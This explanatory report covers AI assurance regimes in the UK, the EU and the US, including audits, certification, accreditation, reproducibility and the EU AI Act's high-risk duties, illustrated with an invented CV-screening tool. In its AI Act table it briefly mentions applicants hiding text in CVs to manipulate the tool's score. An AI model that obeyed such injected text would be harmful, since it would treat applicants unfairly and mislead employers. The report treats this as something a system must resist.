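# AI assurance in the UK, EU and US: what it requires, and the place of third-party verification and reproducibility

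## What AI assurance is, and what it means to verify or reproduce a result

AI assurance is the work of finding out whether an AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, deserves trust, and telling the people who need to know. The usual definition, from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), is that assurance "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs. Evaluating means weighing its risks and effects, for instance against the benchmarks in a standard. Communicating covers internal reports, public statements and, in the longer term, certificates. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of assurance as a profession, adopts the same definition but notes that people often use "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms.

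AI assurance aims for justified trust, meaning that people's confidence in a system matches how trustworthy it is. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, describes how people may trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse to use one that does. Justified trust is hard to achieve because buyers and members of the public usually lack the information or expertise to check what a developer tells them.

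A job applicant whose CV is sifted by an AI tool is one such person, and CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021) uses that case as its illustration. The example here is an invented product of the same kind. A vendor sells employers a tool that compares each CV with a job description and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters invite applicants who score above a threshold set by the employer. The vendor built the tool on a large language model licensed from another company and has customers in the UK, the EU and New York. The vendor claims that the tool picks suitable people and treats men and women alike. The applicant sees neither the score nor the evidence for the claim.

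### Where the practice comes from

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. A company's directors prepare its accounts, an independent firm examines them, and investors who cannot inspect the books themselves rely on the firm's opinion. CDEI adopted the accounting profession's five elements of an assurance engagement, and they fit the screening tool fairly well. The engagement has three parties (the vendor, the auditor, and the employer who relies on the auditor). It has a consistently measurable subject matter, such as the shares of women and of men the tool passes, and criteria, such as how much those shares may differ. It needs enough evidence of good enough quality, and it ends in a conclusion.

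AI assurance deliberately borrowed from financial audit. *What is AI assurance in practice*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that Emre Kazim, a co-founder of Holistic AI, and his colleagues at University College London set out to audit algorithms as seriously as accountants audit finance, and that their work fed into the CDEI roadmap. But the agreed criteria used in financial audit did not carry over. CDEI found in 2021 that AI auditors had no commonly accepted standards, so their conclusions rested heavily on their own judgement. The UK government later wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

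Testing laboratories and certificates come from product safety. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of children's products, which independent laboratories must test before sale in the United States. The regulator combines those tests with penalties, market surveillance and a recall system. Carnahan and Phelps also warn that a test is only as useful as its standard. If a standard for coffee pots covers the cord but not the heating element, passing the test doesn't show that the pot is electrically safe.

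Reproducibility is a scientific requirement that an EU expert group included in its guidance on AI. On 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented what became the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. PANELFIT, an EU research project on the ethics and law of information technology, lists the group's four components of technical robustness and safety as resilience to attack; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and "reliability and reproducibility". The guidelines had no legal force. They came with a pilot checklist that included a heading for reliability and reproducibility, but the group warned, in a passage that appears in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, that following the checklist was not evidence of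 legal compliance.

### Who checks whom

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, sets out the standard vocabulary for checking products. It classifies checkers by their relation to the thing they check. The first party provides it, which here means the vendor. The second party has an interest in using it, which here means the employer, though ISO/IEC also place consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators in this class. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing being checked. A consultant who audits the vendor on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still a first party.

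Groves and colleagues instead class an auditor as a second party if it has a contract with the company under audit, and as a third party only if it has none. An independent firm that the vendor pays would therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition but a second party under theirs. The terms below follow ISO/IEC, so who pays the auditor is a separate question.

Five activities need keeping apart, and the last column of the table shows each of them at work on the screening tool.

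| Activity | What it is | Who may do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model or system does, reported as a result | Any party | The vendor runs 10,000 CVs through the tool and reports the pass rates |
| Audit | An examination against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion | Any party | A firm compares the vendor's records and pass rates with a published rule |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure that shows whether a product, process or body meets specified requirements | Any party, unless a law or scheme reserves it | The vendor works through a legal checklist before sale |
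| Certification | A written statement that requirements are met | A third party | A certifier issues a certificate for the tool |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifier, tester or inspector is competent and impartial | An accreditation body | The accreditor examines the certifier and never opens the tool |

Conformity assessment is the broadest of these terms. ISO/IEC include testing, certification and accreditation among its activities, and their definition does not require an independent assessor. A provider may assess its own product and issue a declaration, the ISO/IEC term for a first-party statement of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. The UK government's introduction, by contrast, describes conformity assessment as the work of an independent body.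 A reader who sees the term in a law or a sales brochure therefore has to find out who did the assessment.

CDEI describes accreditation as a way to "check the checkers". The UK's national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI, the British standards body, was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which accreditors also use as their criteria. iTeh's catalogue entry for it, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, lists audit time, team selection, surveillance and the withdrawal of certificates among the standard's subjects. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard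 for accreditors, and that peer assessment by similar bodies can add some confidence.

### A judgment, a system, an organisation

Assurance can apply to very different things, and three matter most for AI. The first is a single judgment, such as the score of 41 that the screening tool gave one applicant on one day. The second is the system, meaning the tool as it behaves across many applicants. The third is the organisation that builds or uses the tool.

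If the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifier has examined its management system and found, among other things, that the company has procedures for identifying and handling risk. The certificate may cover only part of the company, because the "organisation" in the standard can be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. AIQI Consortium adds that a new firm may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational, provided that its procedures are in place and it can show evidence of them. A company could therefore hold the certificate before its tool had scored any real applicants. The certificate doesn't show whether the tool passes women and men at similar rates, which can only be determined by testing the tool.

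A good result for the tool wouldn't show whether the score of 41 is right either. If the tool agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 95 CVs out of 100, it disagrees on five, and the applicant can't tell from the average whether hers is one of them. The software may have misread the dates on her CV, and someone has to look at her case to find out.

Certificates for organisations can still be useful. CDEI argues that complex systems tend to drift towards unsafe conditions unless someone monitors and maintains them, and a management standard exists to make sure that someone does. But people may misread the certificate. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology department, DSIT, drew on focus groups with 35 members of the public. When judging a technology, participants looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, certification or a kitemark. Someone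 who relies on a mark in that way is unlikely to ask what it covers.

### Verifying, tracing, repeating, reproducing

A claim is verifiable if an outsider can check it against evidence without taking the claimant's word. ISO/IEC use "verification" only for claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. In the ISO/IEC sense, the vendor's statement that last year's pass rates were equal can be verified, but its statement that the tool will suit a hospital's recruitment next year can only be validated.

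Some engineers use "verifiability" more narrowly. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, projectvail's post on a technical blog, defines it as the ability to prove, using cryptography or special hardware, that an output came from the model that supposedly produced it. Such a proof could show the rejected applicant that her score of 41 came from the version the auditors tested and not a cheaper substitute, but it could not show that the score was right. projectvail therefore treats accuracy as a separate matter.

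Traceability is a more modest requirement, met when records let someone follow a particular output back to its model version, data and settings. In the applicant's case, the employer would need to have kept the text the software extracted from her CV, the job description, the version of the tool, the threshold on that day, and any change a recruiter made by hand. Without those records, an investigator can study the tool in general but cannot determine what happened to her application.

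The terms repeatability and reproducibility cause more confusion, because neighbouring fields use them differently. In metrology, the science of measurement, both describe how widely results scatter. Repeatability applies when the same operator measures the same thing with the same equipment over a short time, and reproducibility applies when operators, equipment and locations change. For reproducibility, the ISO 5725 standards on the accuracy of measurement methods keep the method and test items fixed and vary the laboratory. A metrologist would expect either term to come with a number, usually a standard deviation.

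Computer scientists distinguish reproducibility from replicability by whose materials the second team used. Under *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery's policy for labelling research papers, a result is reproducible if an independent group obtains it with the author's own code and data, and replicable if the group obtains it with materials it developed independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until May 2020, when its Publications Board swapped them to match the usage of other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records. The same word can therefore mean different things on a badge from 2019 and one from 2021. The EU expert group used "reproducibility" in another sense, to mean that an AI experiment behaves the same way when someone repeats it under the same conditions.

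From here on, repeatability means that the same team, with the same set-up, gets a consistent result again. Reproducibility means that a different party gets a consistent result by following the documented method. Consistent results need not be identical. A tool built on a language model may score the same CV 71 on Monday and 74 on Tuesday, so the two parties have to agree in advance how large a difference they will accept. It is also worth recording each time whether the second party used the first party's materials. ACM conceded in the earlier version of its *Artifact Review and Badging* that rerunning a study with the author's own materials is a weak check, though a useful first step.

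The screening tool illustrates this weakness. Suppose the vendor tests it on 2,000 CVs, half from women and half from men, and it passes 300 women (30%) and 310 men (31%), a ratio of 0.97. A university repeats the test with the same CVs and gets the same figures. But every CV in the set came from a graduate with an unbroken career, and the tool marks down career gaps, which are more common among the women who apply in practice. In real use it passes 20% of women and 31% of men, a ratio of 0.65. The published result is reproducible, but an employer who assumed it described their own recruitment would be badly misled.

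CDEI cites the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to display false emissions figures in testing. A second laboratory that followed the official procedure would have obtained the same false figures. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by changing the method and measuring exhaust on the road.

Conversely, a result can be correct but impossible for outsiders to check. The vendor may have tested its tool properly on 50,000 real applications. But the applications are confidential personal data and the vendor treats the model as a trade secret, so an outsider cannot tell this test from an invented one. Assurance firms name lack of access to information as a barrier, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Good privacy practice can make checking harder still. CDEI points out that deleting or anonymising personal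 data protects people, but a fairness test may need more of it, including data on protected characteristics such as ethnicity.

### Confidence without a guarantee

Even a competent third party with full access cannot promise that a system will never fail, partly because testing a sample can only put an upper limit on the likely error rate. Suppose an auditor draws 300 applications at random and finds that the tool handled all of them without serious error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore rule out an error rate above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out a lower one. An employer with 100,000 applicants a year might still see close to a thousand serious errors.

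That calculation also assumes that next year's applicants resemble the sample, that the vendor does not update the model, and that the auditor looked for the right kind of error. The last assumption may be the weakest. CDEI says that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than mistakes in coding or testing, and a performance test shows only whether a system meets the requirements it was given. Repeating the checks after a certificate is issued, known in conformity assessment as surveillance, helps with updates but not with a badly chosen requirement. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software has a precisely stated property. CDEI does not think it can guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair, because there is no single precise statement of fairness to prove.

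ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is meant to convey assurance but does not, on its own, provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". CDEI also warns that false certainty can increase harm, since people stop looking for a danger once they believe someone has ruled it out.

An assurance case is one way to show how much confidence the evidence supports. It is a structured document that contains a claim, the evidence, and the argument connecting them. The form comes from safety engineering, where British operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil installations have to write safety cases. For the screening tool, the claim might be that version 3.1, when UK retailers use it to fill shop jobs, passes women at no less than 0.9 times the rate of men. The evidence might be a test on 20,000 past applications. The argument then has to establish that those applications resemble the ones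 retailers now receive, that the vendor tested the version it sells, and that retailers use the same threshold as the test. A critic can accept the test result and still reject the claim, for example by showing that most retailers set a higher threshold.

A known weakness of assurance cases is that the party with most to gain usually writes them. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. Someone independent still has to inspect the reasoning that an assurance case sets out.

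### Four questions for any framework

The UK, the EU and the US each have rules or voluntary schemes that would cover the screening tool, its vendor or the language model underneath. They differ in subject and legal force, but the same four questions apply to each. Is the assurance about a test result, a sound process or compliance with a law? Who checks, and who chooses and pays the checker? How much may the checker see, from a handful of outputs to the model, its data and the company's internal records? And could another party get the same result by following the documented method?

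A short example in the UK government's introduction shows how these questions apply. A company has built its own AI system to sift job candidates, and it hires an outside auditor to look for bias in the system's outcomes. The auditor, a third party, agrees the scope with the company's staff and asks for data and access to the systems. It finds that applicants from one area are more likely to get through, which matters because a home address may be a proxy for ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then recommends changes and helps the developers make them, so any later audit by the same firm would partly be a review of its own advice. The example doesn't address the fourth question, since it mentions no published method and no second auditor who could repeat the work.

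## The UK: a voluntary market for third-party assurance

No general UK law requires companies to have their AI systems audited. Since its March 2023 white paper, the government has asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The regulators rely on powers they already hold. The DRCF, a forum where the competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators coordinate their digital work, says its members can investigate firms and hold them accountable for how their AI systems operate. The financial regulators have consistently signalled that they will use existing frameworks instead of writing AI-specific rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI in FS* (2026).

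Assurance is one way for a company to show a regulator or customer that its system meets those principles. The government's 2024 introduction lists several techniques: risk assessment; impact assessment, which considers how a system could affect people; bias audit; compliance audit, which checks whether a company has followed its own policies and the law; conformity assessment; and formal verification. Companies may use any of them or none. When DSIT surveyed business leaders for its 2024 report, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 62% with bias audits, the most directly relevant technique for a CV-screening tool. 35% knew of red teaming, which is deliberately attacking a system to elicit harmful behaviour.

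In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government announced plans for binding requirements on the handful of firms that develop the most powerful AI systems. The bill would not have covered ordinary software vendors, and a year later Groves and colleagues described it as "on uncertain footing".

### The size of the market

The government sees AI assurance as both a safeguard and an industry worth growing. DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the industry, and in November 2024 reported 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,570 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in). Only 84 of these firms are specialists. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 are companies that adopt AI and do the work in-house,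 so an employer looking for an independent firm has far fewer than 524 to choose from. DSIT thinks developers may be the largest group because they have better access to information about the models.

The government's 2025 roadmap for the industry gives two totals without explaining the difference. The foreword repeats the figure of 524 companies, while the introduction cites the 2024 analysis for a total of 161 "UK-based" firms. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161, so the lower figure can't come from leaving some groups out. The wording suggests that 161 firms are based in the UK and 524 supply the UK market from anywhere, but neither document confirms this. The figure of 524 is safer to quote because DSIT shows what it consists of.

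The forecasts differ even more. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, which works out at about 18.5% a year. The roadmap's figure for the same year is £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption are dealt with. That would take growth of about 30% a year.

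### The roadmap of September 2025

The UK government published its roadmap on 3 September 2025 and named four barriers to a larger and better third-party market: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation.

Quality comes first because buyers can't easily tell a good assurance service from a bad one. Practitioners can already obtain certificates, but when the government wrote the roadmap, none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and the technical standards for AI were unfinished. The government also cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. DSIT had earlier described the same research more cautiously, as counting tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" a problematic metric.

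The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute to identify what AI auditors need to know, including risk management, law, ethics, the relevant sector, and a system's wider effects on society. Those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

Access to information matters most for verification. The government says an assurance provider may need to see the requirements that define the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the company's governance documents for it. Some services need only the documents, while others need full access to the system's inner workings. Clients withhold information because it is commercially sensitive, or because they don't know what the auditor requires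 and fear sharing too much. The remedies under consideration are guidelines on sharing information, transparency standards, and secure computing environments where an auditor can test a system without exposing private data. None of these would give an auditor a right of access. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has piloted a secure environment of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

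Assurance firms need to innovate so that testing methods keep up with the models, but they have little money for research and few places to do it jointly with developers.

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. It could support a professional certificate or register, so that AI auditors would hold a qualification much as accountants do. It could promote a quality mark for a particular process, such as a firm's method of auditing for bias. Or UKAS could accredit the assurance firms themselves.

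The government decided to start with the people who do assurance, mainly because the other two options depend on standards that are missing or very new. A quality mark for a bias audit might imply that experts agree on how to do one when they don't. It would also be hard to update as methods improve, and hard to apply to firms that combine several processes differently for each client. The government was also concerned about cost. Security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the expense. Accreditation is difficult because one set of requirements would have to cover firms that do very different work. A profession can start with a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, and the government points to the UK Cyber Security Council as a model. But it thought that setting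 up a regulator for the profession immediately might be premature.

That order is sensible, but it postpones the harder problem. Without an agreed method, two well-qualified auditors can still reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

The government treats certification of AI products as "beyond the scope of this work", although an employer choosing a screening tool would probably find it most useful. It gives no reason, and adds only that its plans would complement a product regime if one emerged. The roadmap's focus on the quality of assurance providers may be sufficient reason. The objections to process certification also apply more strongly to products. A certifier would need an agreed standard for what a CV-screening tool must achieve, and the vendor might change the underlying language model a week after certification.

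### Where reproducibility comes in

The roadmap presents reproducibility as a selling point of one commercial service, BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing, which examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. The government commends BSI for basing the service on technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 24027, which covers measuring bias, to ensure its "consistency and replicability". It suggests that future certification against that standard could help show that auditors' processes are consistent and replicable. But it does not require anyone to meet these criteria, and did not include them in the tasks it set for the new profession.

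Suppose two auditors test the screening tool on the same CVs from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and experienced recruiters have judged 400 of the women and 500 of the men qualified.

| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the tool passes | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 375 of 1,000 (37.5%) | 0.80 |
| Qualified applicants the tool passes | 280 of 400 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |

Two auditors can assess the same system and report different results without either making a mistake. Suppose one compares all applicants and finds that women pass at 0.8 times the rate of men, while the other compares only qualified applicants and finds no difference. Each could repeat the work and get their own result again. For them to agree, someone would have to settle beforehand which measure to use and who decides which applicants are qualified.

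### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and UKAS accreditation

The UK's fullest chain of third-party checks is for management systems, because UKAS examines the certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. In September 2025 UKAS announced that a first group of seven certifiers, including BSI, Intertek and LRQA, was close to accreditation and that 12 more organisations were progressing their applications. It was also watching certifiers at work (known as witnessed assessments) in the UK, the US, China and India.

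The table sets these marks beside the planned professional certificate and an independent test of the tool.

| Mark or report | What the checker examines | What the employer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by the vendor | The vendor's policies, roles and reviews | The vendor has procedures for finding and handling AI risks | Whether the tool treats women and men alike |
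| UKAS accreditation of the certifier | The certifier's competence and impartiality | A competent body issued the certificate | Anything more about the vendor |
| Professional certificate held by an auditor (planned) | The auditor's knowledge and skills | The auditor is qualified | Whether another auditor would agree |
| Independent test of the tool | The model, its data and its outputs | How one version did on one test | How the next version will do, or how the tool will treat this employer's applicants |

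A second certifier could repeat an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the standard is public. But anyone repeating it would need the vendor's cooperation, because the evidence consists largely of the vendor's internal records and answers from its staff.

The government also thinks that accredited certification of management systems may be the most feasible way to raise quality among assurance firms in the near term. A client could not tell from such a certificate whether a particular audit was right.

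### What has happened since

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, the body meant to build the profession, took nine months to appear. It began work in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS chairs it. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a framework of skills and competencies, and map the information that assurance providers need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). AI auditing will probably be the first specialism to get a professional certificate.

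The consortium's members have their own interests. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and its certification expertise makes it an obvious candidate to run one. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the consortium's industry group and represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI, some of which auditors will want to examine. Organisations with such interests often help to start professions. The map of information needs will be the best early test of the arrangement, because a useful map must include information that clients would prefer not to share.

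Two other projects concern methods. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, has launched a Centre for AI Measurement. It would be a likely place to work out how much AI test results vary between laboratories, which metrologists expect to know for other measurements. The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of assuring highly capable systems, and planned to open the first round in spring 2026. At the end of November 2026, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as well under way. Its summary of progress includes the consortium and the measurement centre but not the fund.

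The roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister and reshuffled the cabinet in July 2026, with Kanishka Narayan as AI minister (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*). The consortium and the measurement centre have continued under Burnham. On 12 October 2026, his ministers added a new theme by promising support for "AI verification", which they described as checking that claims about how AI systems "have been developed, tested and assessed" stand up to scrutiny (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). They said details would follow "in the coming months", but committed no specific sum of money and placed no duty on developers. The promise is still closer to the question of reproducibility than most of the roadmap, because a trained auditor can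 do little with a claim that nobody can check.

Most of the October announcement concerned cyber defence and autonomous AI agents, and the larger sums have gone to similar areas. Twelve days later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute to spend on testing, research and developing technical standards, more than ten times the size of the assurance fund. Narayan has said the government will "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers are considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, but they have not proposed compulsory audits for ordinary business software.

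### Buyers who rely on the vendor's word

Finance provides good recent evidence on whether companies need independent assurance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Their share of the systems that firms classed as highly material was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

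Only 24% of the buyers said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's safety assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. Most of these firms therefore depend on what this report calls first-party assurance. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

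These figures show a need for independent assurance more clearly than a demand for it, because a firm that takes its supplier's word has not paid anyone to check it. Some firms evidently want to know more, since 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI systems. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, and the regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Finance is also one of the sectors where DSIT found demand for assurance most developed, so retailers and other employers may well check their suppliers less.

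### For and against leaving it to the market

The best argument for a voluntary system is timing. If Parliament required audits now, auditors would have to use standards that are still in draft or barely tested, and companies would pay for reports of uncertain worth. There may not be enough competent auditors to write them. A single rule would also fit badly across products as different as a CV-screening tool and a driverless car. Meanwhile, companies already face some commercial pressure to provide assurance. techUK, whose members include firms that sell assurance, reports that investors ask for evidence of it before investing, that insurers take it into account, and that procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

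Regulators also deny that using existing powers amounts to doing nothing. The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank did not accept this description.

The case against a voluntary market starts with Frontier Economics' finding that both supply and demand were below their potential. It attributed this to information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failures. The screening tool illustrates the first two. An employer who can't judge the tool usually can't judge an audit of it, so a cheap, shallow audit may sell as well as a thorough one. Applicants gain most from a thorough audit, but they aren't the vendor's customers and pay nothing.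 A vendor that suspects its tool is biased has the least reason to commission one. DSIT's research found that most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation, which gives them a reason to prefer a reassuring report to a thorough one.

Some of the demand also comes from other countries' laws. DSIT cites a DRCF study suggesting that a growing number of UK buyers look to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when buying assurance. The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also saw regulation as a significant driver of the profession, but thought market forces could help while governments were deregulating. They warned that certifying assurance professionals is "not a silver bullet", because it may do too little to make practice consistent or effective.

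A briefing published by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, with the UK Day One Project calls for a three-year roadmap to mandatory assurance standards, harmonised with the EU and the US. It also proposes £50 million in prizes and milestone payments for specific technical goals. By allowing three years, the briefing accepts much of the government's point about timing, but whether the voluntary stage should have an end remains in dispute. The government considers the market too immature for process certification and accreditation to deliver their full benefits, but it has not said what would count as a mature market, or what it would do if voluntary assurance failed to spread.

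### The screening tool in the UK

Suppose a British retailer wants to use the tool to fill shop jobs. The Equality Act 2010 forbids the retailer to discriminate, including through a practice that looks neutral but puts women at a disadvantage without good justification. Data protection law requires it to assess the risks before processing personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The retailer carries out that assessment itself, and neither law obliges it or the vendor to bring in an outside auditor. DSIT's March 2024 guidance for companies that buy and use AI in recruitment is not legally binding.

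The vendor can therefore choose its own assurance, or sell its tool without any. It could complete AI Management Essentials, a free government self-assessment that draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the US risk management framework. It could also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or hire a firm to audit its tool for bias. If it commissions an audit, the vendor picks and pays the auditor, agrees the criteria, and decides how much the auditor may see and whether anyone else reads the report. A second firm could not reproduce the audit's result without a published method and some access to the test data.

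The retailer has some leverage before it signs the contract. It can ask which measure of fairness the auditor used, and whether the version, threshold and CVs in the test match its own. It can also insist on a right to have another firm repeat the test. Buckley makes a similar argument about infrastructure operators, most of which buy AI instead of building it, and adds that evidence a supplier can reuse with several customers saves everyone money. For the screening tool, evidence can be reused only between employers with similar applicants. A national supermarket chain could probably get these terms from the vendor, but a shop with six employees will have to accept the product without them.

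The rejected applicant can ask the retailer for the personal data it holds about her, which would normally include her score of 41. If she thinks the tool discriminated against her, she can complain to the data protection regulator or bring a claim in an employment tribunal. She has no general right to see an audit of the tool, and the vendor may never have commissioned one.

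## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment of high-risk systems

In the EU, the screening tool's vendor will have to assess its product whether or not a customer asks. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires anyone who sells a high-risk AI system in the EU to carry out a conformity assessment first, wherever the seller is based. For most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring tools, the seller does the assessment itself.

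The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. The Act calls a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name a "provider", and an organisation that uses the system a "deployer". Here the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

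### What makes a system high-risk

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the screening tool.

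Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The vendor probably could not claim this exemption on the ground that its tool only prepares a list for recruiters, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include predicting how someone will perform at work. If the vendor still claimed the exemption, it would have to document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on these distinctions by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

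### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds one for the company behind it.

| Article | What the provider must do | For the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and test the system | Decide before testing how far the pass rates of women and men may differ |
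| 10. Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Include applicants with career gaps |
| 11. Technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance, before sale | Describe the version, data, test methods and results |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Record when the tool scored a CV, and with which version |
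| 13. Transparency | Give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | Tell employers which jobs and applicants the tests covered |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let a recruiter set aside a score |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and keep to it | Resist hidden text that an applicant adds to a CV to raise the score |
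| 17. Quality management | Run a documented quality management system | Keep written procedures for testing, updates and incidents |

The Act leaves most numerical requirements to the provider. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but doesn't specify them. Suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool decides that women must pass at no less than 0.9 times the rate of men, with 95% confidence. It tests 1,000 CVs from women and 1,000 from men, and the tool passes 300 women and 310 men, a ratio of 0.97. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.70/300 + 0.69/310), or about 0.068, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85–1.10. The tool fails because the interval extends below 0.9. With ten times as many CVs and the same pass rates, the interval narrows to 0.93–1.01, and the tool passes. If the vendor had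 chosen a threshold of 0.8, the tool would have passed the smaller test.

The vendor must set its threshold before the test, so it can't pick one afterwards to fit the result. But Article 9 would still let the vendor choose an easy threshold if it could defend the choice as appropriate.

Article 10 addresses the weakness of a test set made up entirely of graduates with unbroken careers more directly. It requires test data to be sufficiently representative of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and to take account of the setting. A vendor that tested only on those graduates and then sold the tool for recruiting shop staff would be in breach, even if another laboratory could reproduce its figures exactly.

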